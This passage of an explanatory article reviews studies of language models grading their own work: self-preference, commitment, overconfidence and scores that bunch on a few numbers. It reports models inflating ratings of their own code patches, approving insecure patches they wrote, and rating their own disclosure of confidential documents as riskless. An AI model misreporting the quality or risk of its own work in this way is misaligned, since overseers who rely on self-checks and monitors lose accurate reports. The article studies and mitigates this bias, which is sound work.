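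Much of the variation comes from how the question is asked. When a judge must choose between two equally good answers, even a slight preference counts as a full win, whereas ratings show the size of the preference. Suppose a judge adds 0.02 to the score of its own work on a scale from 0 to 1, and its scores for two equally good answers otherwise differ randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05. It will then choose its own answer about 66 percent of the time instead of 50. A study of choices would therefore find a strong bias in a judge whose ratings look almost fair.

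## Why a model is easier on work it has just written

The studies that isolated self-bias mostly showed judges unlabelled text in a new conversation, and the average effect was small. But an agent that rates its own code often does so in the same conversation where it received the request and wrote the code. Models tend to score the same code higher there than in a new conversation. The code's quality and style cannot explain the difference, since the code is identical.

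Researchers have proposed four explanations for a model's leniency towards its own work: self-recognition, familiarity, missing knowledge and commitment. The first two are the oldest. In the self-recognition explanation, a judge scores a text higher because it recognizes the text as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models better at identifying their own summaries of news articles also preferred them more strongly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced the preference to familiarity instead, because judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity.

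Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely tokens each time. A model writes by picking tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. Stock phrases usually have low perplexity too, whoever wrote them, so the familiarity explanation predicts that the judge will also overrate those.

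One explanation is missing knowledge. The model may repeat its mistake when it grades, as with the maths answers that Chen and colleagues studied. Another is commitment, which comes from the conversation rather than the text. The model has already given an answer, so it gives a rating consistent with having given it. People do something similar when they put more money into a failing project because they started it.

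| Explanation | What raises the score | What should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | The judge identifies the work as its own | Looking only at work that the judge fails to recognize |
| Familiarity | The work has low perplexity for the judge, whoever wrote it | Comparing texts of equal perplexity |
| Missing knowledge | The judge cannot see the error | Comparing with other authors' errors that are just as hard to see |
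| Commitment | The conversation shows the judge giving the answer | Moving the work to a fresh context |

### The same work in three places

A chat consists of user turns and assistant turns, and models learn in training to write the assistant turns. Khullar and colleagues had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the same work in three different places in a chat. In the fresh context, the work appears in the user's turn as a proposal to rate. In the same-turn format, the model writes the work and rates it in one reply. In the next-turn format, the work is in the assistant's previous turn, and the user then asks for a rating. The models rated code for correctness and security, and actions on a computer for risk.

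The clearest result concerns GPT-5's ratings of its own code patches, checked against the results of a test suite. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

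For one of the ten models, the AUROC was 0.99 when it graded its patches in a fresh context, 0.92 when it graded them in the turn after writing them, and 0.89 when it graded them in the same turn. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order was therefore about 1 in 100 in a fresh context, 8 in 100 in the next turn, and 11 in 100 in the same turn.

The AUROC fell because failing patches gained more points than passing ones. Adding the same number of points to every patch would have left it unchanged. The uneven gain may be partly a ceiling effect, since patches that already score near the top have little room to rise. It narrows the gap between bad and good work and lets more bad work clear a fixed threshold. In one of the security tests, the bias made models five times more likely to approve an insecure patch.

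Some individual ratings swung across the whole scale. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

The bias was strongest when a model rated its own work in its own turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared in Claude's turn. Across all pairs of models, ratings were inflated mainly when the judge had also written the work. A developer who tests a self-grading system on stored code from another source would therefore probably miss the problem.

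There were exceptions. Ratings also shifted for a set of computer actions that none of the models had produced. Placing essays from an outside source in the model's own turn made three models more lenient and seven harsher, by as much as 2.4 points for Gemma 3 27B.

Neither familiarity nor missing knowledge can explain the shift alone, because the patch and the model's knowledge are the same in all three formats. A tendency to stand by whatever appears in the assistant's turn is not a sufficient explanation either, because it should have raised the scores of other models' patches too. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognize their own answers in some way.

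Khullar and colleagues varied the hidden reasoning budget of Claude Sonnet 4 in the code-security test and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. They tested only one model in one setting, but the result does not support the idea that the model merely needs more reasoning to find the fault.

### Telling a model who wrote the work

If recognition matters, telling a model that it wrote something might also make it more lenient. Khullar and colleagues tested this by showing models identical insecure patches in a fresh context, with a note that the model had written the patch, a note that another model had, or no note. A model's average ratings under these three conditions typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Moving the patch to the model's own turn had a much larger effect.

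*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did find an effect of labels. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models wrote none of the sentences, so the sets did not reflect their writing style. The same models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence. Each set appeared once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

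The self-label produced ratings 0.43 points higher than the other-label. It made almost no difference who had actually chosen the set (0.02 points), and the label had just as large an effect when it was false.

Much of that gap arises because judges give lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Compared with the unlabelled ratings that Chae and colleagues also collected, the self-label raised scores by about 0.15 points on average across the ten judges, and the other-label lowered them by about 0.28. Individual models differed. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets labelled as its own and left the others unchanged, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for sets labelled as another model's.

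In a second experiment, the same models rated research proposals from 1 to 10. The self-label raised the overall score by 0.2 points and the novelty score by slightly more, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to when their effects are measured as a share of the scale's range. The label effect was about 7 percent for story elements and 2 percent for research proposals, and the half-point spread that Khullar and colleagues saw is 5 percent. Stated authorship probably has a small effect that is easier to see when quality is a matter of taste. Familiarity and missing knowledge cannot explain this effect, because a label doesn't change the work or what the judge knows about the subject.

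### Answers too short to recognize

Unlike a code patch, the letter of a multiple-choice answer contains no clues to its author. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how confident they were in such answers. The researchers presented each of the four options as the answer, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's.

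The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 18 points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". It was 16 points when the researchers measured the probability the models gave to the word "true" after asking whether the answer was correct. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 11, 22 and 8 points. The effect also appeared in mathematics and factual questions without multiple-choice options.

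Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have pushed confidence the other way, as would any tendency to look harder for faults in a model's own answers.

Moving the answer to the user's turn removed only part of the overconfidence. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's four confidence scores should add up to 100 percent. Depending on the method, the total was between 198 and 315 percent when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and between 135 and 243 percent when it was in the user's.

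This is good evidence for a simple form of commitment, because the models had not chosen most of these answers and had no style to recognize. But the wording of the confidence question changed along with the answer's position, from "your answer" to "the answer", so some of the difference may come from stated authorship.

The results are also somewhat at odds with those of Khullar and colleagues, who found little effect when another model's patch was placed in the judge's own turn. One possible reason is that a long patch may contain signs that another model wrote it, which a single-letter answer does not. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

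*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests why a stated confidence score might respond to such things. Eight models answered questions and reported their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and either committed to sending it to a fictitious user or replaced it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

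Stated confidence could predict a model's decision to answer or withhold better than it predicts correctness, even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below 60 percent confidence, for example, its confidence predicts the decision perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran therefore used a second measure in four of the models, the probability that the model gave to its chosen option, which predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. After Kumaran removed everything the two measures shared, the rest of stated confidence still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

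A self-score may thus partly reflect how inclined the model is to keep its answer. If so, the model could score an answer higher because it appears in the model's own turn, even though this makes the answer no more likely to be right. Kumaran did not vary who supplied the answer, so the experiment supports this explanation only indirectly.

### Leniency in a fresh context

Some models still favour their own work in a fresh context, which commitment cannot explain. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied rubrics that ask for a yes or no on each criterion instead of a score. Twelve models judged their own and each other's outputs as pasted text, outside the conversations that produced them.

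For code, each criterion was a test that the program had to pass, so the correct verdict was known. Pombal and colleagues looked at the tests that a program had really failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it. They then divided each judge's rate for its own programs by its average rate for programs from unrelated models:

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
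|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 failed only 337 of 5,685 tests, so wrongly passing 128 of those failures raised its pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. That error is modest in a benchmark table, but at the same rate a system that relies on self-grading to find bugs would miss nearly four in ten of them.

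The effect was weaker on simple instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas, where eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1 but only two of the results were statistically significant. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. Both Llama models graded their own failures more strictly than those of other models. The reference grades for that benchmark came from a majority vote of five models, which is less reliable than a code test.

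A model may pass its own faulty work because it lacks the knowledge to spot the mistakes, especially since a strong model's few mistakes tend to be subtle. Pombal and colleagues confirmed that better models' failures were harder to judge. They then restricted the comparison to tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times more likely to pass its own program, depending on the other model. These ratios are smaller than the original figure, which suggests that difficulty explains some of it but not all.

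This control has a gap because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. GPT-5's program may fail because of a misreading that GPT-5 repeats as a judge. GPT-5 also passed failing programs from GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, about 12 times as often as those from unrelated models. Shared misreadings or a shared style could explain that.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested the role of difficulty by having judges choose between two answers. On questions where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse. If the judge chooses the other model's bad answer as often as its own, self-preference does not explain the choice. This control addresses the main doubt about Chen and colleagues' finding that a model usually prefers its own wrong answers. When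 Roytburg and colleagues used it to repeat the experiments of four earlier studies, only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the stronger judge made fewer mistakes than the weaker one, but a larger share of them favoured its own answers, a pattern the overall figure does not show. On general requests, Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, voted for the worse answer about half the time, whether that answer was its own or another model's, so it could not tell good answers from bad ones. Qwen2.5 32B voted for its own worse answer only 22 percent of the time, but that was 12 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' worse answers.

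### Length, perplexity and recognition

Pombal and colleagues also checked which properties of an output were associated with the bias. On code, the ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.3 for the longest quarter. On medical answers it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on simple instructions there was no clear trend. Length may matter on code because long programs are harder to check for errors.

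Perplexity did not account for the bias. The test used nine open-weight judges because measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities. Among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity, the judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failing programs as those of unrelated models. The ratio was close to 1 on the other two benchmarks, where these judges showed little self-preference overall. Familiarity could still have some influence, because a quarter is a broad group and a judge's own outputs may have the lowest perplexity within it. At higher perplexities, there were too few of the judges' own outputs for a reliable comparison.

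Whether a judge recognized its own output separated the cases better. The same nine judges classified each output as their own or not. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for its own programs that it failed to recognize. The gap was smaller on medical answers (1.01 against 0.78) and on simple instructions (1.16 against 1.09).

This fits the claim by Panickssery and colleagues, but it doesn't prove that recognition causes the leniency. A judge may both pass a program and identify it as its own because the program looks right. The judge could also recognize its own text by its familiarity, in which case the familiarity and recognition explanations are compatible.

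The story experiment by Chae and colleagues suggests that familiarity with one's own choices is not enough to produce self-preference. Each model tended to choose characteristic story elements, and a simple classifier could identify which model had produced a set 51 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. Yet without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly the same scores to everything. However, Chae and colleagues did not measure perplexity, and the differences between models' choices may have been too faint for the judges to recognize.

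### What a fresh context removes

Familiarity is the weakest of the four explanations. It cannot account for the effects of labels or of position in the conversation, and the bias on code persisted among low-perplexity programs. Commitment best explains why a score rises when the work appears in the model's own turn, although for longer work, commitment also seems to require some form of recognition. Missing knowledge explains much of the leniency of weak judges. Recognition and repeated misreadings remain plausible explanations for stronger judges' bias in a fresh context, but no experiment has yet distinguished between them.

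Grading in a fresh context should therefore remove the part of the bias that comes from commitment. In the code test by Khullar and colleagues, a judge with a fresh context could again separate passing from failing patches almost perfectly. But a fresh context doesn't give the judge new knowledge, and the judge can still recognize its own style. General leniency also remains, since confidence scores were inflated even for answers in the user's turn.

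It is uncertain how much a fresh context helps in ordinary reviewing. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts. The study tested finding errors rather than scoring, and its measure was F1, which combines the share of errors the reviewer found with the share of its reports that were right.

| Review | F1 |
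|---|---|
| Fresh context, work only | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh context, work and original request | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7% |

Review in a fresh context was clearly better only than a second review in the same conversation. Its lead over a single review in the same conversation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Song reported a significant advantage in the first version of the paper, but withdrew the claim after averaging over repeated runs and excluding one run whose records could not be verified.

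The experiment may understate the benefit of a change of context. Song planted the errors, so Claude may have been less likely to defend them than errors it had made itself. Song also cites work by Tsui on 14 open models without reasoning, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors in outside text. These models had the knowledge to correct the errors, so a change of context should help them more.

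Phrases such as "your patch" in the new prompt bring back some of the information that the fresh context was meant to remove. Most of the judges that Chae and colleagues tested also marked work down when it was attributed to "another language model". Leaving the author out of the prompt avoids both effects. A fresh context takes some extra computation, because a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse what the model has already processed.

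## Why scores bunch on a few numbers, and what the bunching costs

A fresh context can remove some of a model's leniency towards its own work, but models use few of the numbers on a rating scale. Dai and Wang had six models answer 3,136 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model used 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of its ratings.

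| Model | Commonest score | Share of reports | Correct when reporting it | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 76% |

The most common score was always too high, by 10 to 29 points. It also carried little information. When Gemini reported absolute certainty, it was right 79 percent of the time, barely more than its overall rate of 78 percent.

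Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its reports over the scale. If *p* is the share of reports that a score receives, the entropy in bits is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the scores. A model that always gives the same score has an entropy of 0 bits, one that uses two scores equally often has 1 bit, and one that uses all 101 equally often has 6.66 bits. Dai and Wang report entropies between 0.95 bits (Gemini) and 1.88 bits (Llama 4 Maverick). The Gemini figure is lower than the shares they report for it imply, which is between 1.4 and 1.7 bits. Even at that higher entropy, Gemini's reports were only about as varied as if it had used three scores equally often.

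### Confidence on other scales

Dai and Wang repeated the test on shorter scales, scales that started higher and scales with unusual limits such as 0–73. They compared the results using meta-d', a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is highly confident in 80 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. On a standard bell curve, those percentages correspond to 0.84 and −0.25, and meta-d' is the difference, 1.1. A model that is highly confident in 90 percent of its right answers and 57 percent of its wrong ones also gets 1.1, so a general tendency to be confident doesn't affect the measure.

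Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d' divided by a matching measure of task performance. An efficiency of 1 means the confidence scores reflect all the available information, and 0 means they reflect none.

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | .84 | .68 | .78 | .55 |
| 0–10 | .90 | .73 | .85 | .61 |
| 0–20 | .95 | .79 | .89 | .68 |
| 0–50 | .91 | .75 | .81 | .63 |
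| 0–100 | .92 | .74 | .82 | .62 |
| 20–100 | .90 | .76 | .80 | .60 |
| 60–100 | .69 | .58 | .63 | .43 |
| 0–73 | .85 | .67 | .76 | .53 |
| 3–38 | .72 | .50 | .64 | .40 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model, including a seventh that Dai and Wang added for this comparison, but its lead over 0–100 was only .03 to .08. Raising the lower limit of the 0–100 scale to 20 made little difference. Raising it to 60 hurt every model, because the models kept reporting numbers near 100 even though 60 now meant no confidence. The middle 90 percent of Qwen3-30B's reports spanned little more than one point, or 3.1 percent of that range.

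Unusual scale limits weakened the preference for round numbers but didn't remove it. On the 0–100 scale, 89 to 97 percent of reports were multiples of five. On the 3–38 scale, only 7 of the 36 permitted values are multiples of five, but they still made up 58 to 68 percent of reports. Up to 21 percent of models' reports on the 3–38 scale fell clearly outside the permitted range.

The efficiency figures are less reliable than the counts of scores. Dai and Wang rescaled every report to run from 0 to 1 and treated those above 0.9 or 0.95 as highly confident. A report of 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, so a model that reports 95 on both can drop below the cutoff because of the rescaling alone.

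Some of the published figures also contradict each other. If Gemini was right about as often when it reported 100 as it was overall, its AUROC could not be much above 0.6, however well its other scores separated right answers from wrong ones, yet Dai and Wang report 0.79. The advantage of the 0–20 scale is therefore a tentative finding, but other studies have found similar bunching with different models and tasks.

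### Grades for finished work

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini respond to 2,284 problems and requests and then grade its own responses. On a scale of 0 to 5, it gave 78.9 percent of them a 5. Many of those responses may have deserved a 5. On science and mathematics questions with known answers, the model's self-scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.913.

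In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a ceiling effect in the grading of research mathematics. For each problem, they chose nine model-written solutions, four correct and five wrong. Two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions a score near 10 on a scale of 1 to 10, which good work cannot explain because more than half the solutions were wrong. Two judges from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family spread their scores across the scale. The judges were mostly grading other models' work.

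The judges that spread their scores were only slightly better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.69 for the GPT-OSS judges and 0.69 and 0.66 for the Qwen judges. One likely reason for the small gap is that each judge graded every solution 64 times and Son and colleagues averaged the results. A solution that gets 10 in 60 runs and 9 in the other 4 has a lower average than one that always gets 10, so averaging can separate solutions that would tie in a single run. A system that asks for only one self-score doesn't have this advantage.

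Bunching can occur without leniency. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared scores from 33 configurations of language model judges with scores from workers, who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The scale ran from 1 (needs complete rework) to 9 (superior quality without edits). Of the 33 configurations, 29 gave lower average scores than the workers did. Two of them, based on GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also graded the full set of 45,796 responses, and each gave a 9 to fewer than one in 2,000. At the other extreme, Llama-3.3-70B gave almost everything an 8.

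In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models peer-review 1,000 papers submitted to two machine learning conferences. The models' ratings were higher than the human reviewers' and varied less. Their confidence scores were also high, and varied so little that the researchers did not calculate agreement for them.

GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other, even though its scores fell in a narrow range. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for GPT-5 and 0.34 for the humans at one conference, and 0.26 and 0.24 at the other. But the humans agreed little with each other, and the other four models agreed with them less than GPT-5 did. Those four models' ratings also showed almost no agreement between two versions of the prompt, so the prompt's wording affected their scores more than the papers did.

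### What alignment training changes

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This second stage, often called alignment training, is known to make a model's answers less varied. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also makes the scores a model gives less varied. They compared how four small base models and their aligned versions scored translations and grammar corrections that none of the models had written.

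On a scale of 0 to 9, the aligned models often gave scores close to 8, while the base models spread theirs more widely. Sato and colleagues measured this difference with kurtosis, which is high when most scores are close to one value and a few are far from it. For English-to-German translations, the kurtosis of Gemma's scores rose from 0.3 before alignment to 128 after, while the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.5.

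The overall pattern is less consistent than that example. Kurtosis rose in all 12 grammar-correction comparisons but in only 15 of the 28 translation comparisons. It rose least often for translations from Nepali and Sinhala, perhaps because those languages are rare in alignment data.

Kurtosis is also an imperfect measure of bunching. A judge that gave half its outputs a 3 and the other half an 8 would have the lowest possible kurtosis, despite using only two numbers. Some of the aligned models with low kurtosis may therefore have bunched their scores at two values instead of one.

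Going back to a base model does not solve the problem, since the aligned version's scores correlated better with human scores in 32 of the 40 comparisons. A base model often fails to follow the grading instructions, and the randomness this adds spreads its scores out without making them useful.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model pick less likely tokens more often, has a similar drawback. It reduced the bunching in the two datasets where Sato and colleagues tried it, but accuracy peaked at about the models' default temperatures, 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other three.

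Sato and colleagues also sampled ten scores for each output and averaged them, giving less weight to numbers that the model used more often than human raters did. For the German translations, this reweighting reduced Mistral's kurtosis from 53 to 3, but its correlation with human scores fell from .20 to .15. Llama's correlation rose from .35 to .38, but reweighting can't add information that the sampled scores lack.

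### Favourite numbers

A model generates its score as text, so the score depends partly on which numbers the model tends to produce regardless of the work being graded. Dai and Wang examined the probabilities that two open-weight models gave to different confidence scores. On a 0–100 scale, multiples of five had 92 to 94 percent of the probability among the leading candidates. On a 0–20 scale, they still had 67 to 70 percent, although only 5 of the 21 permitted values are multiples of five.

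Dai and Wang suggest that models prefer round numbers because these are common in training text. They did not count how often each number appears in that text, so this remains a hypothesis. People also tend to state their confidence in round numbers, and models could have learned that habit instead. The number 100 does seem to have an effect of its own. When Dai and Wang changed the upper limit from 100 to 97, efficiency fell slightly for all six models.

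*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) provides clearer evidence that models can tend to give a particular number regardless of its meaning. In the study, models graded 1,600 summaries of news articles on five-point scales that started at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Two small Qwen2.5 models tended to give a 2 both on the scale from 0 to 4, where it is the middle score, and on the scale from 2 to 6, where it is the lowest.

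Human raters would presumably rank the summaries in much the same order on all four scales, but the rankings of the larger Qwen2.5 14B changed substantially. Its rank correlation with human scores for coherence was .45 on the 0–4 scale, .47 on 1–5, .31 on 2–6 and .34 on 3–7. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation was also lowest on 2–6 (.26), but it was highest on 3–7 (.43).

Fujinuma's remedy, contrastive decoding, uses a smaller model from the same family to estimate the shared preference and subtract it:

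adjusted score of a number = log(probability in the main model) − λ × log(probability in the small model)

The weight λ controls the strength of the correction. Suppose the main model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a score of 2 and 0.4 to a score of 3, while the small model assigns them 0.8 and 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the adjusted scores are −0.58 for the 2 and +0.24 for the 3, so the judge now gives a 3 because the small model's high probability for the 2 counts against it.

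Contrastive decoding raised Qwen2.5 14B's average correlation across the four scales from .392 to .438. Nearly all the gain came from the two scales on which the model had done badly. On the 1–5 scale the correlation barely changed (.468 to .470), so a developer who used that scale could get about the same result without contrastive decoding. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method raised the correlation on two scales and slightly lowered it on the other two.

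The method requires access to token probabilities and a suitable second model. When Fujinuma used a 7B model instead of a 3B one to correct Qwen2.5 14B, the correlation on the 1–5 scale fell to .28. The 7B model was better at distinguishing good summaries, so subtracting its preferences removed useful judgment along with the bias.

### The limits printed in the prompt

The preference for certain numbers causes larger errors when the scale's limits are unusual. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on 13 different scales and converted the scores to percentages of the range. They then tested more ranges to find out which limits increased the errors.

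| Range in the prompt | Commonest self-score | Share of self-scores | Converted to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, the model often gave a 7 instead of the maximum, which lowered the score by 20 points after conversion to a 0–100 scale. On average across the six benchmarks, 81.5 percent of its self-scores differed by more than 10 points from those it gave directly on a 0–100 scale. For the equally narrow range from 6 to 7, the figure was 16 percent.

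An odd upper limit is harmless if the model favours a number close to it. On a range from 1.3 to 2.04, GPT-5-mini often gave a 2.0, which converts to 95 out of 100, and only 12 percent of its scores moved by more than 10 points. The width of the range had a smaller effect. Raising the upper limit from 1.48 to 15.74, while keeping the lower limit at 0.74, reduced the share of large shifts from 16 to 10 percent.

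The size of the problem depends on the task and the judge. Twenty percent of GPT-5-mini's self-scores for open requests and writing changed by more than 10 points, compared with 12 percent for mathematics, science and code. Kim and colleagues also had 17 judges grade GPT-5-mini's answers on both the 0–5 scale and the 0.74–1.48 scale. Changing the scale moved 5 percent of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores by more than 10 points, 13 percent of GPT-5.4's and 99 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's.

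Kim and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt. One listed every permitted score, and the other told the model to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent response. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, 65 percent of mathematics scores had differed from the 0–5 results by more than 10 points. The list reduced that share to 25 percent, and the instruction about the maximum reduced it to 3 percent. On a set of difficult open requests, 72 percent of scores still differed by more than 10 points with the instruction.

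These results measure consistency with the 0–5 scores, which served as the standard, rather than accuracy. On the open requests, GPT-5-mini's average self-score on the 0–5 scale was equivalent to 97 out of 100, so an instruction that makes other scales agree with it may bring back a ceiling effect. Defining the top mark therefore makes most sense when a grader can check whether the definition is met, as with a correct final answer.

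### Choosing the length of the scale

A longer scale allows finer distinctions only if the model uses the extra values. On the 0–100 scale, the models that Dai and Wang tested used at most 28 values, so they would lose little detail on a 21-point scale. A 0–5 scale has only six values and did worse for every model. Together, these results may explain why a medium-length scale did best. Psychologists usually recommend five to seven categories for human raters, partly because people tire of making fine distinctions, which isn't an obvious problem for a model.

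Other evidence doesn't point to a single best scale length. Sato and colleagues compared scales of 1–5, 0–9 and 1–100. For German translations, Gemma's scores correlated best with human scores on the 1–100 scale, while Llama's and Qwen's correlated best on the 0–9 scale. For English grammar corrections, Gemma and Llama did best on the 1–5 scale. Kim and colleagues found that switching GPT-5-mini between ordinary scales, ranging from 0–5 to 0–1000, changed its average self-score on any benchmark by at most about 4 points.

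A scale that starts at 0 or 1 and ends at a round number is therefore safer than one with unusual limits, and 0–20 is a reasonable option for confidence scores. A developer can easily check the choice by collecting a few hundred scores and counting how many distinct values the model uses. This check doesn't need reference scores, but the developer would need them to tell whether a wider spread is also more accurate.

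### What ties cost

As the example of the five outputs showed, compression without rounding or noise keeps a ranking intact, but it makes ties more likely when scores are rounded. If two unrounded scores differ by *d*, where *d* is less than 1, and could fall anywhere on the scale, the chance that they round to the same whole number is 1 − *d*. A judge that shrinks a difference of two points to half a point will produce a tie half the time.

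Even without rounding, noise can make a judge rank outputs in the wrong order, and compressing the scores makes this more likely. Suppose two outputs differ by one point and each score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of half a point. The judge will put them in the wrong order about 8 percent of the time. If it compresses the difference to a quarter of a point and the noise stays the same, the error rate rises to 36 percent.

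The chance of a tie is easy to calculate from the shares of the scores. If a judge gives a particular score to a share *p* of outputs, the chance that two outputs chosen at random both get it is *p*². Adding up the squares for all the scores gives the overall chance of a tie. For a judge that uses four scores with shares of .50, .30, .15 and .05, the result is

.50² + .30² + .15² + .05² = .25 + .09 + .0225 + .0025 = .365

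Such a judge ties 36.5 percent of pairs, compared with 10 percent for a judge that uses ten scores equally often. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equally used scores that would produce as many ties, which here is 2.7. The published shares for real models narrow their tie rates to the following ranges:

| Judge | Chance that two outputs tie |
|---|---|
| Ten scores, equally used | 10% |
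| Llama 4 Maverick, confidence from 0 to 100 | 22–27% |
| Four scores with shares of .50, .30, .15 and .05 | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, confidence from 0 to 100 | 50–52% |
| GPT-5-mini, own responses from 0 to 5 | 62–67% |

A tie is harmful only if the two outputs differ in quality. Suppose 70 percent of a model's answers are right. A perfect grader that gave every right answer a 1 and every wrong one a 0 would tie 58 percent of pairs (.7² + .3²), and every tie would be correct. This is how GPT-5-mini could give itself so many top marks and still separate right answers from wrong ones well. The quality of essays and research plans varies by degree, so most ties between them hide a real difference.

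Llama-3.3-70B is an extreme case in Lyu and Thompson's study. It gave almost every response an 8, so it gave different scores to only 5.1 percent of the pairs that workers had rated differently. It agreed with the workers' order on 63.1 percent of the pairs it did separate. If the tied pairs count as coin flips, its overall accuracy is .051 × .631 + .949 × .5 = .507, barely better than chance. Leaving out the ties would have given 63.1 percent, about the same as the median judge.

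Ties are especially common at the top, where a system that picks the best of several attempts needs a clear winner. Suppose the four-score judge gives its highest score half the time and grades five attempts. If the scores are independent, at least two attempts will tie for first place 84 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the judge that uses ten scores equally. Attempts at the same problem tend to be similar, so ties may be even more common in practice. A developer who can read the model's token probabilities or internal activity may find differences that don't show in the printed score.

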